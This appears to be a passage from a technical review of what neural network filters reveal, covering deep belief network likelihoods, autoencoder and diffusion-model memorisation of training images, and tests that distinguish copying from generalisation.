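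*In All Likelihood, Deep Belief Is Not Enough* (Theis, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2010) applied the same score to a deep belief network, a stack of Boltzmann machines in which each machine learns from the hidden units of the one below. Simon Osindero and Geoffrey Hinton had proposed this network for photographs. Its first layer learned oriented edge filters, and its samples shared some statistics with real patches, such as sparse pixel values. Nobody can compute its log-loss exactly at a useful size, so researchers had judged it mostly by its samples. Theis and colleagues devised a way to estimate the log-loss and checked it on a three-layer version small enough for exact calculation. The estimate was 2.0544 bits per dimension and the true value 2.0551.

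A network with 100 hidden units in each of three layers, trained on whitened 4-by-4-pixel patches, scored worse than a mixture of just two Gaussians, both centred on zero but with different covariances. The estimate of the network's performance probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

The network's first layer shows how a model can have textbook filters and still be a poor description of its data. Given the hidden units $h$, the patch has the distribution

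$$p(x\mid h)=\mathcal N(x;\ Wh+b,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The active hidden units' filters in $W$ add up to determine the centre of a round Gaussian in the space of patches. The hidden units can move this Gaussian but cannot change its width $\sigma$, whereas patches of photographs differ mainly in contrast.

For example, suppose that half of all patches have a variance of 0.1 in each of 15 dimensions and the other half have a variance of 1.9. Two Gaussians with the same centre describe this exactly, and score about 8 bits per patch better than a single Gaussian. Filling the volume of the wider Gaussian would take about 4 billion blobs as narrow as the low-contrast patches require. A network with 100 hidden units has $2^{100}$ blobs, but their centres cannot be chosen independently, because each is a sum of filters from the same set of 100.

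Higher layers change only how often each blob occurs. Theis and colleagues estimated, under favourable assumptions, the score that the usual layer-by-layer training could reach with an ideal second layer, and it was still worse than the score of a mixture of five Gaussians. More hidden units and narrower blobs improved the first layer, so the result is limited to a network of this size on very small patches. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share two authors, Fabian Sinz and Matthias Bethge.

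In both studies, the problem was the assumptions about the filters' activities, not the filters themselves. Filters set the directions along which a model describes an image. The probability density the model assigns to that image also depends on how strong the activities are and which of them occur together, and neither is visible in the weights.

A network can also do very well with Gabor filters if the rest of it is good. In *Gabor is Enough*, Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang (2022) forced every filter of a 30-layer denoising network to be a Gabor function, so training could adjust only six numbers per filter. On photographs with moderate noise, the network's squared error was about 3% higher than with unconstrained filters, although it had 66,000 parameters instead of 507,000. An unconstrained network cut down to 64,000 parameters did no better than the Gabor one. Performance improved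 a great deal when the strength of each filter could vary from layer to layer, a property that is lost when each filter's picture is stretched to the full grey scale.

### Reusing filters on other tasks

In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues measured how well features transfer between tasks in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They randomly split ImageNet's classes into two halves and trained a deep network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, kept them fixed, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy, and deeper layers transferred less well.

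If first-layer filters work nearly as well for classes the network has never seen, they contain little that is specific to its training images. Anything the network has stored about individual images is more likely to be in later layers, where inspecting first-layer filters cannot reveal it.

Yosinski and colleagues also remarked that networks trained on photographs learn Gabor-like filters and colour blobs so regularly that researchers who get anything else suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. This rule is sensible, but unusual filters are much stronger evidence of failed training than the usual filters are of success. Suppose one network in ten has failed to train properly, and the usual filters appear in 99% of the good networks and half of the failed ones. A network without the usual filters then has an 85% chance of being a failure, while finding them only lowers the chance of failure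 from 10% to about 5%. The rule also doesn't help detect memorisation unless networks that memorise have unusual filters.

Edge filters transfer moderately well to digits. In the comparison by Labusch and colleagues, ready-made Gabor functions gave 75 errors and principal components computed from the digits gave 92. Filters learned from the digits by sparse coding and independent component analysis gave 55 and 58. For these two sparse methods, adapting the filters to handwriting seems to have removed about 20 errors.

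### Lower reconstruction error, worse features

Reconstruction error on held-out images is an obvious way to compare autoencoders, and it can pick the wrong one. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, constructed artificial data for which they could work out why. Each data point has $d$ dimensions and contains two hidden directions $u$ and $v$, which we can treat as perpendicular and of unit length:

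$$x=\lambda u+S(\nu v+z)$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, and $S$ shrinks the data along $v$ until its variance there is also 1. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\nu$ differ for each data point. In the main example, $\lambda$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and $\nu$ is $-\sqrt2$ when $\lambda$ lies between −0.67 and 0.67 and $+\sqrt2$ otherwise, which makes the two values equally likely.

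Since $\nu$ is the same for $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, the average of $\lambda\nu$ is zero, and $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are uncorrelated. But the size of $\lambda$ determines $\nu$, and the average of $\lambda^2\nu$ is about 1.21. The variance of the data is 2 along $u$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction, including $v$. Principal component analysis can therefore find $u$ but not $v$.

Conde Mendes and colleagues trained autoencoders with a single hidden unit, whose filter $w$ is also its basis function:

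$$\hat x=w\,\sigma(w^{\top}x)$$

With a linear unit, $\sigma(s)=s$, training finds the leading principal component, so the filter points along $u$ and has no systematic overlap with $v$. With a rectified linear unit, training finds both directions. The extra variance first pulls the filter towards $u$. The unit's output then depends partly on the square of $\lambda$, because a rectified linear function is curved overall, and the square of $\lambda$ is correlated with $\nu$. Early in training, the overlap $m_v$ of the filter with $v$ changes approximately as

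$$\frac{dm_v}{dt}\approx -C_3\,m_u^2,$$

where $m_u$ is the overlap with $u$ and $C_3$ depends on the data and on $\sigma$. The S-shaped function tanh is symmetric in such a way that $C_3$ is zero, and it missed $v$ in this example. It can find $v$ when $\nu$ is correlated with the cube of $\lambda$ instead of its square.

The linear autoencoder nevertheless always has the lower reconstruction error. For a filter $w$ of unit length and any output $c$,

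$$\|x-cw\|^2=\|x\|^2-(w^{\top}x)^2+(c-w^{\top}x)^2 .$$

The last term is zero only if $c=w^{\top}x$, which is what a linear unit computes. A linear unit therefore does at least as well as a nonlinear one for any direction, and its best direction is the leading principal component. In simulations with 2,000 dimensions, the linear autoencoder had the lowest error on both training and held-out data.

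To test the features, Conde Mendes and colleagues labelled each data point by which side of zero it falls on along $v$, and predicted the label from the sign of $w^{\top}x$. The linear autoencoder performed at chance, and the rectified linear one did much better. Even among nonlinear units, lower held-out error did not always mean better classification. The rectified linear unit had a higher held-out error than ELU, a smoother variant, but classified better given enough data.

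The test favours the nonlinear autoencoders because the labels depend on the direction that the linear autoencoder cannot find. If the labels had depended on $u$, the linear autoencoder would have had the advantage, particularly since it needed fewer data points to find $u$. Conde Mendes and colleagues' data also have no spatial layout, so neither filter could look like an edge or a stroke. But the example shows that someone who uses held-out reconstruction error to choose a model or decide when to stop training can end up with one that missed the structure they were looking for.

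In photographs, coarse patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance, so a model with few units can reduce its squared error most by learning those and ignoring edges. With a full set of filters, reconstruction error no longer distinguishes one set from another. The 169 principal components and the 169 independent components of Labusch and colleagues can each reconstruct any 13-by-13 patch perfectly, but the principal components gave 92 classification errors on the test digits and the independent components gave 58.

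Conversely, filters that look identical can give different errors. Eichhorn and colleagues rounded each output to a multiple of a fixed step, reconstructed the patch and compared the error with the number of bits needed to store the rounded outputs. They tested two versions of independent component analysis that differed only in the scale of each filter, so pictures of the filters would look the same after contrast stretching. The version whose basis functions all had the same length in pixel space did considerably better. Principal components did better still, needing up to one bit less per dimension for the same error.

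The wave-shaped filters won this comparison because they are orthogonal, even though the oriented filters gave the less redundant code. Rounding divides the space of patches into small boxes and replaces every patch with the centre of its box. Orthogonal basis functions of equal length give cubes, while the basis functions from independent component analysis meet at other angles and give slanted boxes, whose corners lie farther from the centre. In a two-dimensional illustration by Eichhorn and colleagues, slanting the boxes raised the total squared error from 0.42 to 0.99 at the same number of bits.

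## Small and large training sets: filters that copy images and filters that hold statistics

The 196 stroke filters that Ranzato and colleagues learned from MNIST are too few to store the 60,000 training digits one per filter. With about 306 digits for every unit, a model that reconstructs all of them well has to use each unit for many digits. Those digits might share a stroke or the average shape of a group of similar digits, so the count alone does not predict that the filters will be strokes. A model with at least as many units as training images can use a separate unit for each image, and its filters could be the training images themselves. The same model should therefore learn different filters from a handful of images than from many thousands.

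### What a small denoising network learns

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for their denoising autoencoder with one layer of $p$ rectified linear units. As before, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\gamma$ sets the penalty on large weights.

The proof assumes that the $n$ training images form clusters, that each image lies close to its cluster's average, and that the averages of any two clusters have a negative dot product. A unit can then respond to one cluster and stay at zero for all the others, so the hidden units split into blocks that each respond to a single cluster. Each block is a linear network on the images of its own cluster, and one can calculate exactly which linear network removes noise best.

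Let $u_1, u_2,\dots$ be the orthogonal directions along which the images of cluster $k$ have the largest sums of squares $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ These are like principal components, except that one does not subtract the cluster's average first. If the cluster has $n_k$ images and its block has $p_k$ units, the columns of both weight matrices are

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_j-n\gamma}{\lambda_j+n_k\sigma^2}}\;u_j ,\qquad j=1,\dots,p_k ,$$

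up to a rotation of these columns among themselves and a small error that vanishes when the noise is weak compared with the gap between clusters. Filters and basis functions are therefore the same. Without weight decay, the network keeps a fraction $s/(s+\sigma^2)$ of an image's component along $u_j$, where $s=\lambda_j/n_k$ is the average square in that direction. At $\sigma=0.2$ it keeps 96% when $s=1$ and only 20% when $s=0.01$, because noise makes up most of what it receives there.

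Copying is the special case in which every cluster consists of one image. The only direction in such a cluster is the image itself, so with $p\ge n$ units the filters are

$$r_i x_i,\qquad r_i=\sqrt{\frac{\|x_i\|^2-n\gamma}{\|x_i\|^4+\sigma^2\|x_i\|^2}},$$

and the remaining $p-n$ units have weights of zero. Take an image with a squared norm of 10 (the sum of its squared pixel values), noise of 0.2 and no weight decay. Then $r$ is $\sqrt{10/100.4}$, or about 0.316. When the network receives a noisy copy of this image, the unit that stores it has an activity of about $0.316\times10=3.16$, give or take 0.2 from the noise. Multiplying by the basis function gives, on average, $0.316^2\times10=0.996$ times the original image.

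The expected squared error for this image is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\|x\|^2}{\sigma^2+\|x\|^2}=\frac{0.4}{10.04}\approx0.0398 .$$

Returning a blank image would give an error of 10, and passing the noisy input through unchanged would give 31.4 for an image of 784 pixels. Storing the image does much better because the unit discards all noise except the part in the direction of the image. The formula doesn't contain the number of pixels.

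The other stored images hardly interfere. If another stored image has the same norm and a cosine of −0.3 with the input, its unit receives about −0.95. That is nearly five standard deviations of the noise below zero, so the unit stays off.

In the generalisation case, there are far fewer units than images, and each cluster contains many images. The sums of squares in a large cluster are close to those of the distribution the images came from, so each block approximates the best linear denoiser for its part of that distribution. The error on new images comes partly from directions for which the block has no unit, and partly from estimating the directions from a finite sample. The estimation error is proportional to $p_k/n_k$, so it shrinks as images are added.

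Both kinds of filter can occur in one network. Large collections of images often contain duplicates, and a cluster of identical images has only one direction, the image itself. Zhang and colleagues show that a solution exists in which some units store the duplicated images while the others hold the main directions of the well-sampled clusters. Weight decay helps explain why duplicated images are stored, because by the formula for the columns, a direction gets a nonzero weight only if $\lambda_j$ exceeds $n\gamma$. With 10,000 images and $\gamma=0.005$, this threshold is 50. An image with a squared norm of 10 that occurs once has $\lambda=10$, which is below the threshold, but one that occurs ten times has $\lambda=100$, so a unit can store it.

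### Five faces against ten thousand

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained the network on celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection, with noise of 0.2. With 5 training images, some filters copied the five faces and the rest were nearly empty. With 10,000 images, no filter copied a photograph, and the filters reflected the statistics of the whole collection.

They also trained sets of such networks at noise levels from 0.02 to 2 and used them to generate images, starting from noise and removing it in steps. The networks trained on five faces produced copies of those faces, while the others produced new ones. Given a noisy photograph of somebody outside the training set, the networks trained on five faces returned a clear picture resembling a training face, while the others kept the features of the person in the photograph.

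The two runs differed in more than the number of images. The small run used a weight decay of 0.01 and 500,000 steps, the large one a weight decay of 0.0001 and 40 million steps, and the learning rates also differed. Zhang and colleagues report that modest changes to these settings shift the result only slightly, and that three optimisers all produced one stored image per unit. They also chose the five faces to be clearly separated rather than sampling them at random.

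When the training images overlapped more, the network still memorised them, but its filters were approximately an orthonormal basis for the space that the images span. Each such filter is a weighted sum of several training images and need not look like any of them.

This matters for digits because they usually overlap. Raw pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two raw digits is never negative, and the assumption behind the copying solution fails for every pair. Subtracting the average digit first helps only a little. If every pair in a set of images has a cosine of −0.1 or lower, the set can have at most 11 members, because otherwise the squared length of the sum of their unit vectors would be negative. Larger sets must include pairs with cosines closer to zero, and then the noise must be very weak to keep the units from interfering with each other. The proof of copying covers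 only small, well-spread sets of images, and the evidence for other sets is experimental.

### One active unit as a sign of copying

In the copying solution, a training image activates one unit strongly and leaves the rest at or near zero. In the generalising solution, it moderately activates all the units of its cluster's block. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to detect copying in much larger diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They add a little noise to a generated image, run the model on it without a text prompt, and compute the standard deviation of the activities in one intermediate layer. They treat a value above a threshold as a sign of copying.

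For example, suppose one unit in a layer of 100 has an activity of 3.16 and the others are at zero. The standard deviation across the layer is 0.31. If 50 units are equally active instead, with the same total sum of squares, each has an activity of 0.45 and the standard deviation falls to 0.22.

They tested the detector on three models and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the original images. The share of copies that it caught is compared here with that of the only earlier method that also works without the prompt:

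| Model | Training images | Copies caught | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | captioned images from the web | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| diffusion transformer | ImageNet | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| EDM | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 1.3% |

On Stable Diffusion, a method that does use the prompt also caught 96.1%. For the other two models, Zhang and colleagues labelled a generated image as a copy if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9, and as original if it was below 0.5. This excludes the images in between, which a detector would find hardest to classify. The CIFAR-10 test used only 100 copies and 100 originals, so a single wrongly flagged original sets its threshold. Even at these rates, most alarms are false when copies are rare. If one output in a thousand were a copy, the detector would flag about ten originals for each copy it caught.

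The detector uses activities and needs an image to start from, so it does not show that copying is visible in the filters of a large network. No single layer of a deep network corresponds to the columns $r_ix_i$. A closer equivalent is the Jacobian, the table of how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. Near a copied image, the Jacobians of Stable Diffusion and EDM had only a few strong directions, and the copied image dominated them. Near images that were not copies, they had many more, which reflected general structure in the data.

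Even the activities may be less consistent than the small network suggests. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding Dori* that different inputs can make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce the same training image with quite different activities, and that two methods for locating the responsible weights identified different weights.

A single unit can dominate a network's response to an image without being a copy of a training image. In Krotov and Hopfield's networks with a large exponent, for most test digits, one memory decided the class, but the memories were blurred templates.

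### Copies spread over a few units

The counting argument assumes that a stored image takes up a unit of its own. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, showed that this need not be so. Their network has only two hidden units, and its inputs are artificial lists of 10,000 numbers. Each number, which they call a feature, is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, and they rescale every input to length 1. Two inputs rarely have a nonzero feature in common. The network computes

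$$x'=[\,W^{\top}Wx+b\,]_+$$

and learns to reproduce its input.

After training on a small number of inputs, the rows and columns of $W$ showed no clear pattern. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the two activities for each training input as a point in the plane, the points formed a regular polygon with one corner per input, because the network was storing the inputs themselves. After training on a large number of inputs, the network arranged five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely ignored the others.

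A polygon can store inputs because the bias $b$ can cancel the overlap between corners. Suppose there are $T$ inputs with no nonzero features in common, and the corners lie at distance $L$ from the origin. When the network receives one input, it also partly switches on the features of the neighbouring inputs, in proportion to $L^2\cos(360°/T)$. A negative bias of the same size removes them, and inputs farther around the polygon end up below zero, where the brackets remove them too. The correct input is left with strength $L^2(1-\cos(360°/T))$, which must equal 1. This requires $L=1.2$ for five inputs and $L=22.5$ for 100. Two units can therefore store 100 inputs exactly, but with large, finely tuned weights. Each unit's filter is then a weighted sum of all 100 inputs, so neither filter resembles a stored input.

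This trick is much harder with images, because digits and photographs share most of their pixels. For the 2006 digit model, counting weights is more useful than counting units. Its encoder and decoder together have about 307,000 weights, and the training digits have 47 million pixels, or about 153 per weight. Digits can be compressed a good deal, but not nearly enough for the model to store all of them precisely.

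Between the two regimes, Henighan and colleagues found a range of training set sizes in which the error on new inputs got worse before it got better, a pattern called double descent. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication they published alongside the paper, saw the same three stages, though the features appeared at about 20,000 inputs instead of 5,000. The point at which the network switched to learning features depended on how often the features occurred, but not on the weight decay. In his runs, the network learned features once each had occurred roughly ten times in the training set, though this rule held less well with more than two hidden units.

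Jermyn also repeated single inputs in the training set. Two or three repeats made no difference, but when one of 30,000 inputs occurred five times, the network stored that input along with four features and dropped the fifth feature. Zhang and colleagues derived the same mixture for duplicated images.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how large a model must be before it starts copying its training data. They drew the data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters and used a denoiser that is also a mixture, with an adjustable number of components $M$. They counted a generated sample as a copy if the nearest training example was at most a third as far away as the second nearest. As $M$ increased, the share of copies rose from almost none to almost all over a short range. It passed one half when $M$ reached about four fifths of the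 number of training examples, or about 160 components for 200 examples.

Buchanan and colleagues explain the switch by comparing training losses. A denoiser that stores only some of the examples has a higher loss for each one it leaves out, and this extra loss falls steadily as $M$ grows. Eventually it drops below the loss of the denoiser for the true distribution, which fits the training examples slightly less closely than copies of them do. They had to fit their weights for different noise levels, but with those weights fixed, the prediction was also accurate for settings they had not used in the fit. So copying does not require a component for every training example. However, 196 units for 60,000 digits is a third of one percent, which is far below four fifths.

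### Autoencoders that return their training images

These networks either learn to remove noise or compress their input into a tiny hidden layer. A plain autoencoder without noise has less need to memorise, since it can learn to pass its input through, but large ones often memorise anyway.

*Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies autoencoders large enough to fit every training image exactly. If the network has a single linear layer and its weights start at zero, it learns to project any input onto the span of the training images, so its output is always a weighted sum of those images. For example, after training on 100 digits, it turns a photograph of a cat into a blend of those digits.

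In deeper networks, a training image can be an attractor. Suppose a network reproduces a training image $x$, so that $f(x)=x$. The image is an attractor if starting from a slightly altered version and repeatedly feeding the network its own output leads back to $x$. For example, if each pass halves the difference from $x$, ten passes reduce it about a thousandfold. In general, $x$ is an attractor when every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of $f$ at $x$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

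Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a fully connected network with ten layers of 1,024 units on 500 small photographs until the error was below $10^{-8}$. All 500 photographs became attractors. They then started from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, repeatedly feeding the network's output back in as its input. Every run ended at one of the 500 training photographs, although the training objective did not require this.

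Another of their networks stored 2,000 MNIST digits. After a single pass, its output for a new digit looked much like the input, but repeated passes led to a training digit. Somebody who checked only the reconstruction of new digits would have concluded that the network generalises. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues proved that, for any training set, a network with one hidden layer can have an arbitrarily small average error on new images and still have every training image as an attractor. Their construction needs $(n+1)d$ hidden units for $n$ images of $d$ pixels, which is 79,184 for 100 digits. The attracting regions in such a network may be tiny, though, so this memorisation may have little effect on how the network handles ordinary inputs.

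Having more units than images did not guarantee storage. When Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler trained networks with 512 units per layer on 100 digits, the number of digits stored as attractors depended on the depth:

| Hidden layers | Digits stored, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 49 |
| 26 | 94 |
| 31 | 99 |

The single-layer network had five units for every digit but stored none of the digits in this sense. Zhang and colleagues' network, which also has one hidden layer, stored its five faces, but its task was to remove noise, which directly rewards pulling nearby inputs towards a training image.

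The theory behind the attractors is less complete than the experiments. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler's proof that they form covers only networks trained on a single example from particular starting weights. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) analyses very wide networks and finds that with several examples the outcome also depends on the norm of the inputs, so the single-example result does not fully explain that case. *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?* (2023) treats recovering the training images from a trained network as a reconstruction problem. It notes that a perfect fit usually needs a middle layer with more units than there are training images, which agrees with the counting argument.

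Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, found attractors in autoencoders of ordinary size too, but these were often general prototypes instead of stored images. They trained 30 convolutional autoencoders, with 2 to 512 units in the narrowest layer, on MNIST and two other image sets. In networks with 2 to 16 units in that layer, the attractors closely matched particular training images and the error on new images was high. In networks with more units there, the attractors matched training images less closely and the error on new images was low.

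This seems to contradict the counting argument, since the smallest networks seemed to copy their training images the most. Fumero and colleagues attribute it to underfitting, since a network with two units in its narrowest layer can produce only a small family of shapes. They measured how similar an attractor was to the nearest training image, and among many thousands of digits, one is nearly always close to any typical-looking digit. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that the network stored that particular digit.

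Running a diffusion model from pure noise each time erases any trace of the previous image, so diffusion models need a modified procedure. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes adding a limited amount of noise, removing it and repeating. Moderate noise led to memorised logos and web page templates, and stronger noise led to richer memorised pictures.

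### What template filters and local filters imply

The generalising solution of Zhang and colleagues can produce filters that look like whole training images, so this resemblance alone does not show that a model has copied its data. Suppose that every image differs from its cluster's average by at most 30% of the average's length. A bound in their proof then implies that the cluster's leading direction lies within about 6 degrees of the average. If the cluster has one unit, the filter is almost exactly the average image. If it has several, the rotation chosen in the proof gives each filter an equal share of the average, which keeps all the cluster's units switched on. A model of this kind trained on well-separated groups of digits would have filters that look like templates without having stored any individual digit.

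A filter that closely resembles a training image may be a copy of that image or an average of many, because an average can be close to all of its members. In the example with 30%, the cosine between the average and each image in the cluster is at least 0.95. The second-best match distinguishes the two cases, since a stored digit is much closer to one training image than to any other, while an average is about equally close to many. The criterion that Buchanan and colleagues apply to generated samples would also work for filters after rescaling, but it requires access to the training set. It also misses images that a network has stored as mixtures, like the overlapping ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

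When a model has separate filters and basis functions, a check for copied training images also has to examine the right set. Zhang and colleagues' network learned nearly equal filters and basis functions even when they trained the two sets of weights independently. But in independent component analysis with very few images, the training images can appear as basis functions while the filters that pick them out look quite different.

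Local filters seem to be evidence against the network having memorised digits, since no small piece of stroke contains a whole digit. This argument has some merit for a network with one hidden layer. If every filter and basis function is at most five pixels wide, changing an input pixel can only affect the output up to four pixels away, so the network can't recognise a stored 7 from its top bar and then draw the stem in a single pass.

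Depth removes this limit. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues proved that a linear convolutional autoencoder with filters three pixels wide needs at least $s-1$ layers to memorise images of $s$ by $s$ pixels, however many filters each layer has. This is because memorising an image in a linear network requires every output pixel to depend on every input pixel, and each layer extends a pixel's reach by only one pixel in each direction. For MNIST, the minimum is 27 layers. Networks that shrink the image between layers need far fewer. One such nonlinear network, trained on ten CIFAR-10 photographs, returned one of the ten in a single pass for nearly any input.

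Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) give the clearest example in *Identity Crisis*. They trained convolutional networks with 5 by 5 pixel filters to reproduce a single handwritten 7. Networks with up to five layers learned from that one digit to reproduce almost any input, while a network with 20 layers returned the 7 whatever the input.

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so it has no direct information about position in the image. The 20-layer network got this information from the borders and built up the 7 from there, layer by layer. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave it larger or smaller inputs, the 7 changed smoothly, in a way that showed its position was tied to the corners of the image. Each filter was too small to hold more than a fragment of the digit. With 60,000 training digits, a network of the same depth instead learned to reproduce its input, even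 when the input was not a digit. Both networks had filters of the same size, so filter size doesn't show which one had memorised.

Networks of intermediate depth, trained on the same single digit, did neither. They behaved like edge detectors, apparently because the middle layers lost too much of the image, and edges here were a sign that the network had failed to learn the task.

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues also apply only in a limited way to edges and strokes. They show that the training objective has a local minimum with the given structure. They do not exclude other minima or guarantee that training reaches this one, though the experiments with faces suggest that it often does. The images in the proof have no spatial layout, so shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image would change nothing, and the idea of a local feature has no meaning there.

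In the proof, each unit also serves only one cluster, whereas several kinds of digit can share a stroke filter. If the clusters were the ten digits, the generalising filters would be directions of variation around an average 3 or an average 8, spread over the whole figure. They would look more like templates than like the strokes that Tubiana and Monasson found. Stroke filters therefore fit neither of the proof's two categories, copies of images and statistics of clusters.

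## Tests of outputs: copies, agreement between models and local denoising

Filters can mislead about whether a network stores whole images. A deep network with filters only five pixels wide can output the same image of a 7 for every input, and a filter that looks like a whole digit can be an average of many digits. Tests of a model's outputs avoid both problems because they do not depend on where or how the network stores an image. Researchers designed most of the recent tests for diffusion models.

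### The nearest training image

The most common check is to put each generated image beside its nearest training image. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that this check fails easily. They cropped the top-left 28 by 28 pixels of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, then moved the window down and to the right by one to four pixels. The shifted crops look almost the same as the originals, but a shift of two pixels could make a different photograph the nearest one.

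The check uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences, which works badly for thin strokes. Suppose a 1 is a bar two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. If the bar moves two pixels sideways, all 40 of its pixels lose their ink and 40 others gain it, so the squared distance from the original is 80. A blank image is closer to the original, at a squared distance of 40.

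A model that stored shifted training images would therefore pass the test. This is more likely with large training sets, because they contain more unrelated images that might happen to be closer than the original. Theis and colleagues suggest using distances that reflect human perception and showing several neighbours instead of one.

Buchanan and colleagues tested their samples with the one-third criterion, which they call relatively strict. It compares a sample's distances to its two nearest training images, and many later studies use it. Networks are most likely to store repeated images, but the criterion misses copies of any image that occurs twice in the training set, because the two nearest training images are then equally far from the sample.

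A model can also overfit without producing a close match to any training image, for example by generating only a small fraction of all plausible images. People cannot detect this by looking at samples, because they can view only a tiny share of the possible images.

### Training error and held-out error

A good score on held-out images does not rule out copying. Suppose a model draws from a good distribution $p$ one time in a hundred and otherwise returns a training image with imperceptible noise. It gives every held-out image at least a hundredth of the density that $p$ does, so its log-loss is at most $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits per image worse. Theis and colleagues point out that different models' scores on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of bits. By this measure the copying model would look practically as good as $p$, although 99% of its samples are copies. However,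 it would give training images a far higher density than held-out ones, so comparing the two scores would reveal the copying.

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, compared denoisers' errors on training images with their errors on new ones. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in several stages and then enlarges it again, with 7.6 million weights on between 1 and 100,000 CelebA portraits of 80 by 80 pixels. With 1 or 10 portraits, the network's squared error on the training images fell in proportion to the variance of the noise, as it does for a stored image, but its error on new faces was large however weak the noise was. As the number of portraits grew, the training error generally rose and the error on new faces fell. At 100,000 portraits, the two errors were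 nearly equal at every noise level.

### Two networks, separate faces

The equal errors are averages over many images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also ran a more direct test of convergence. They removed near-duplicates from CelebA, split the rest into two sets with no shared images, trained one network on each, and generated an image from each network using the same starting noise.

| Training images per network | What the two networks generated |
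|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | near-copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | faces similar to a training image, distorted in places |
| 100,000 | nearly identical faces, unlike those in either training set |

The two networks had no training photographs in common, so any agreement between them must come from the distribution of faces or from the design of the network. At 100,000 photographs, the two networks still ended at different faces from some starting points, and their paths separated about halfway through denoising.

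The number of images needed depends on the network, the size of the images and their content. With 20,000 photographs of bedrooms at 32 by 32 pixels, a pair of smaller convolutional networks generated nearly identical images. With 100 photographs of bedrooms at 80 by 80 pixels, the U-Nets generated patchworks of pieces of their training photographs. A patchwork may not be close to any single training image, but comparing two networks still detects this kind of memorisation, because networks trained on different photographs will produce different patchworks.

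Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as the absence of variation between models trained on different samples, and note that this does not establish whether the models are right. For example, two networks that both return their input unchanged agree perfectly but remove no noise.

### Agreement without the main direction

Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, calculated what agreement implies for a very simple model. Their data are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction except one hidden direction $u$, where it is $1+\beta$. The model estimates the covariance matrix from $n$ examples and uses it to turn Gaussian noise $z$ into a sample:

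$$\tilde x(z)=\hat\Sigma^{1/2}z,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n x_kx_k^\top+\sigma^2 I$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ keeps the estimate stable. Maillard and Goldt track three quantities. The first is the overlap of a generated sample with the most similar training example:

$$m=\mathbb E_z\max_k\frac{|\langle x_k,\tilde x(z)\rangle|}{\|x_k\|\,\|\tilde x(z)\|}$$

The second is the agreement between two models that were trained on separate examples and receive the same noise:

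$$q=\mathbb E_z\frac{|\langle\tilde x^{(0)}(z),\tilde x^{(1)}(z)\rangle|}{\|\tilde x^{(0)}(z)\|\,\|\tilde x^{(1)}(z)\|}$$

The third is the overlap of the two models' leading principal components, $Q=|\langle v^{(0)},v^{(1)}\rangle|$, which is high only if the models share a main direction.

When $d$ is much larger than $n$, the overlap with training examples is about

$$m\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n(1+\sigma^2)}} .$$

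With $\sigma=0$ this is 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. So $m$ quickly becomes small as $n$ grows, even though every sample is a weighted sum of training examples when $\sigma=0$ and $n$ is below $d$. The agreement $q$ is more informative here because it stays close to zero until $n$ is a sizeable fraction of $d$.

For larger $n$, the agreement is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\Big(\mathbb E\sqrt{\lambda+\sigma^2}\Big)^2,$$

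where $\lambda$ follows the distribution that the eigenvalues of an estimated covariance matrix have when the true variance is 1 in every direction. The formula does not contain $\beta$. One direction among $d$ hardly affects the cosine between two samples, so the agreement is the same whether or not the models have found $u$. The third quantity depends on $\beta$ and on $\gamma=n/d$:

$$Q=\begin{cases}0 & \gamma<1/\beta^2\\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta^2\gamma-1}{\beta(1+\beta\gamma)} & \gamma\ge 1/\beta^2\end{cases}$$

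With $\beta=0.5$, the threshold is $n/d=4$. These are the values of both quantities with $\sigma=0$:

| $n/d$ | Agreement $q$ | Overlap of main directions $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
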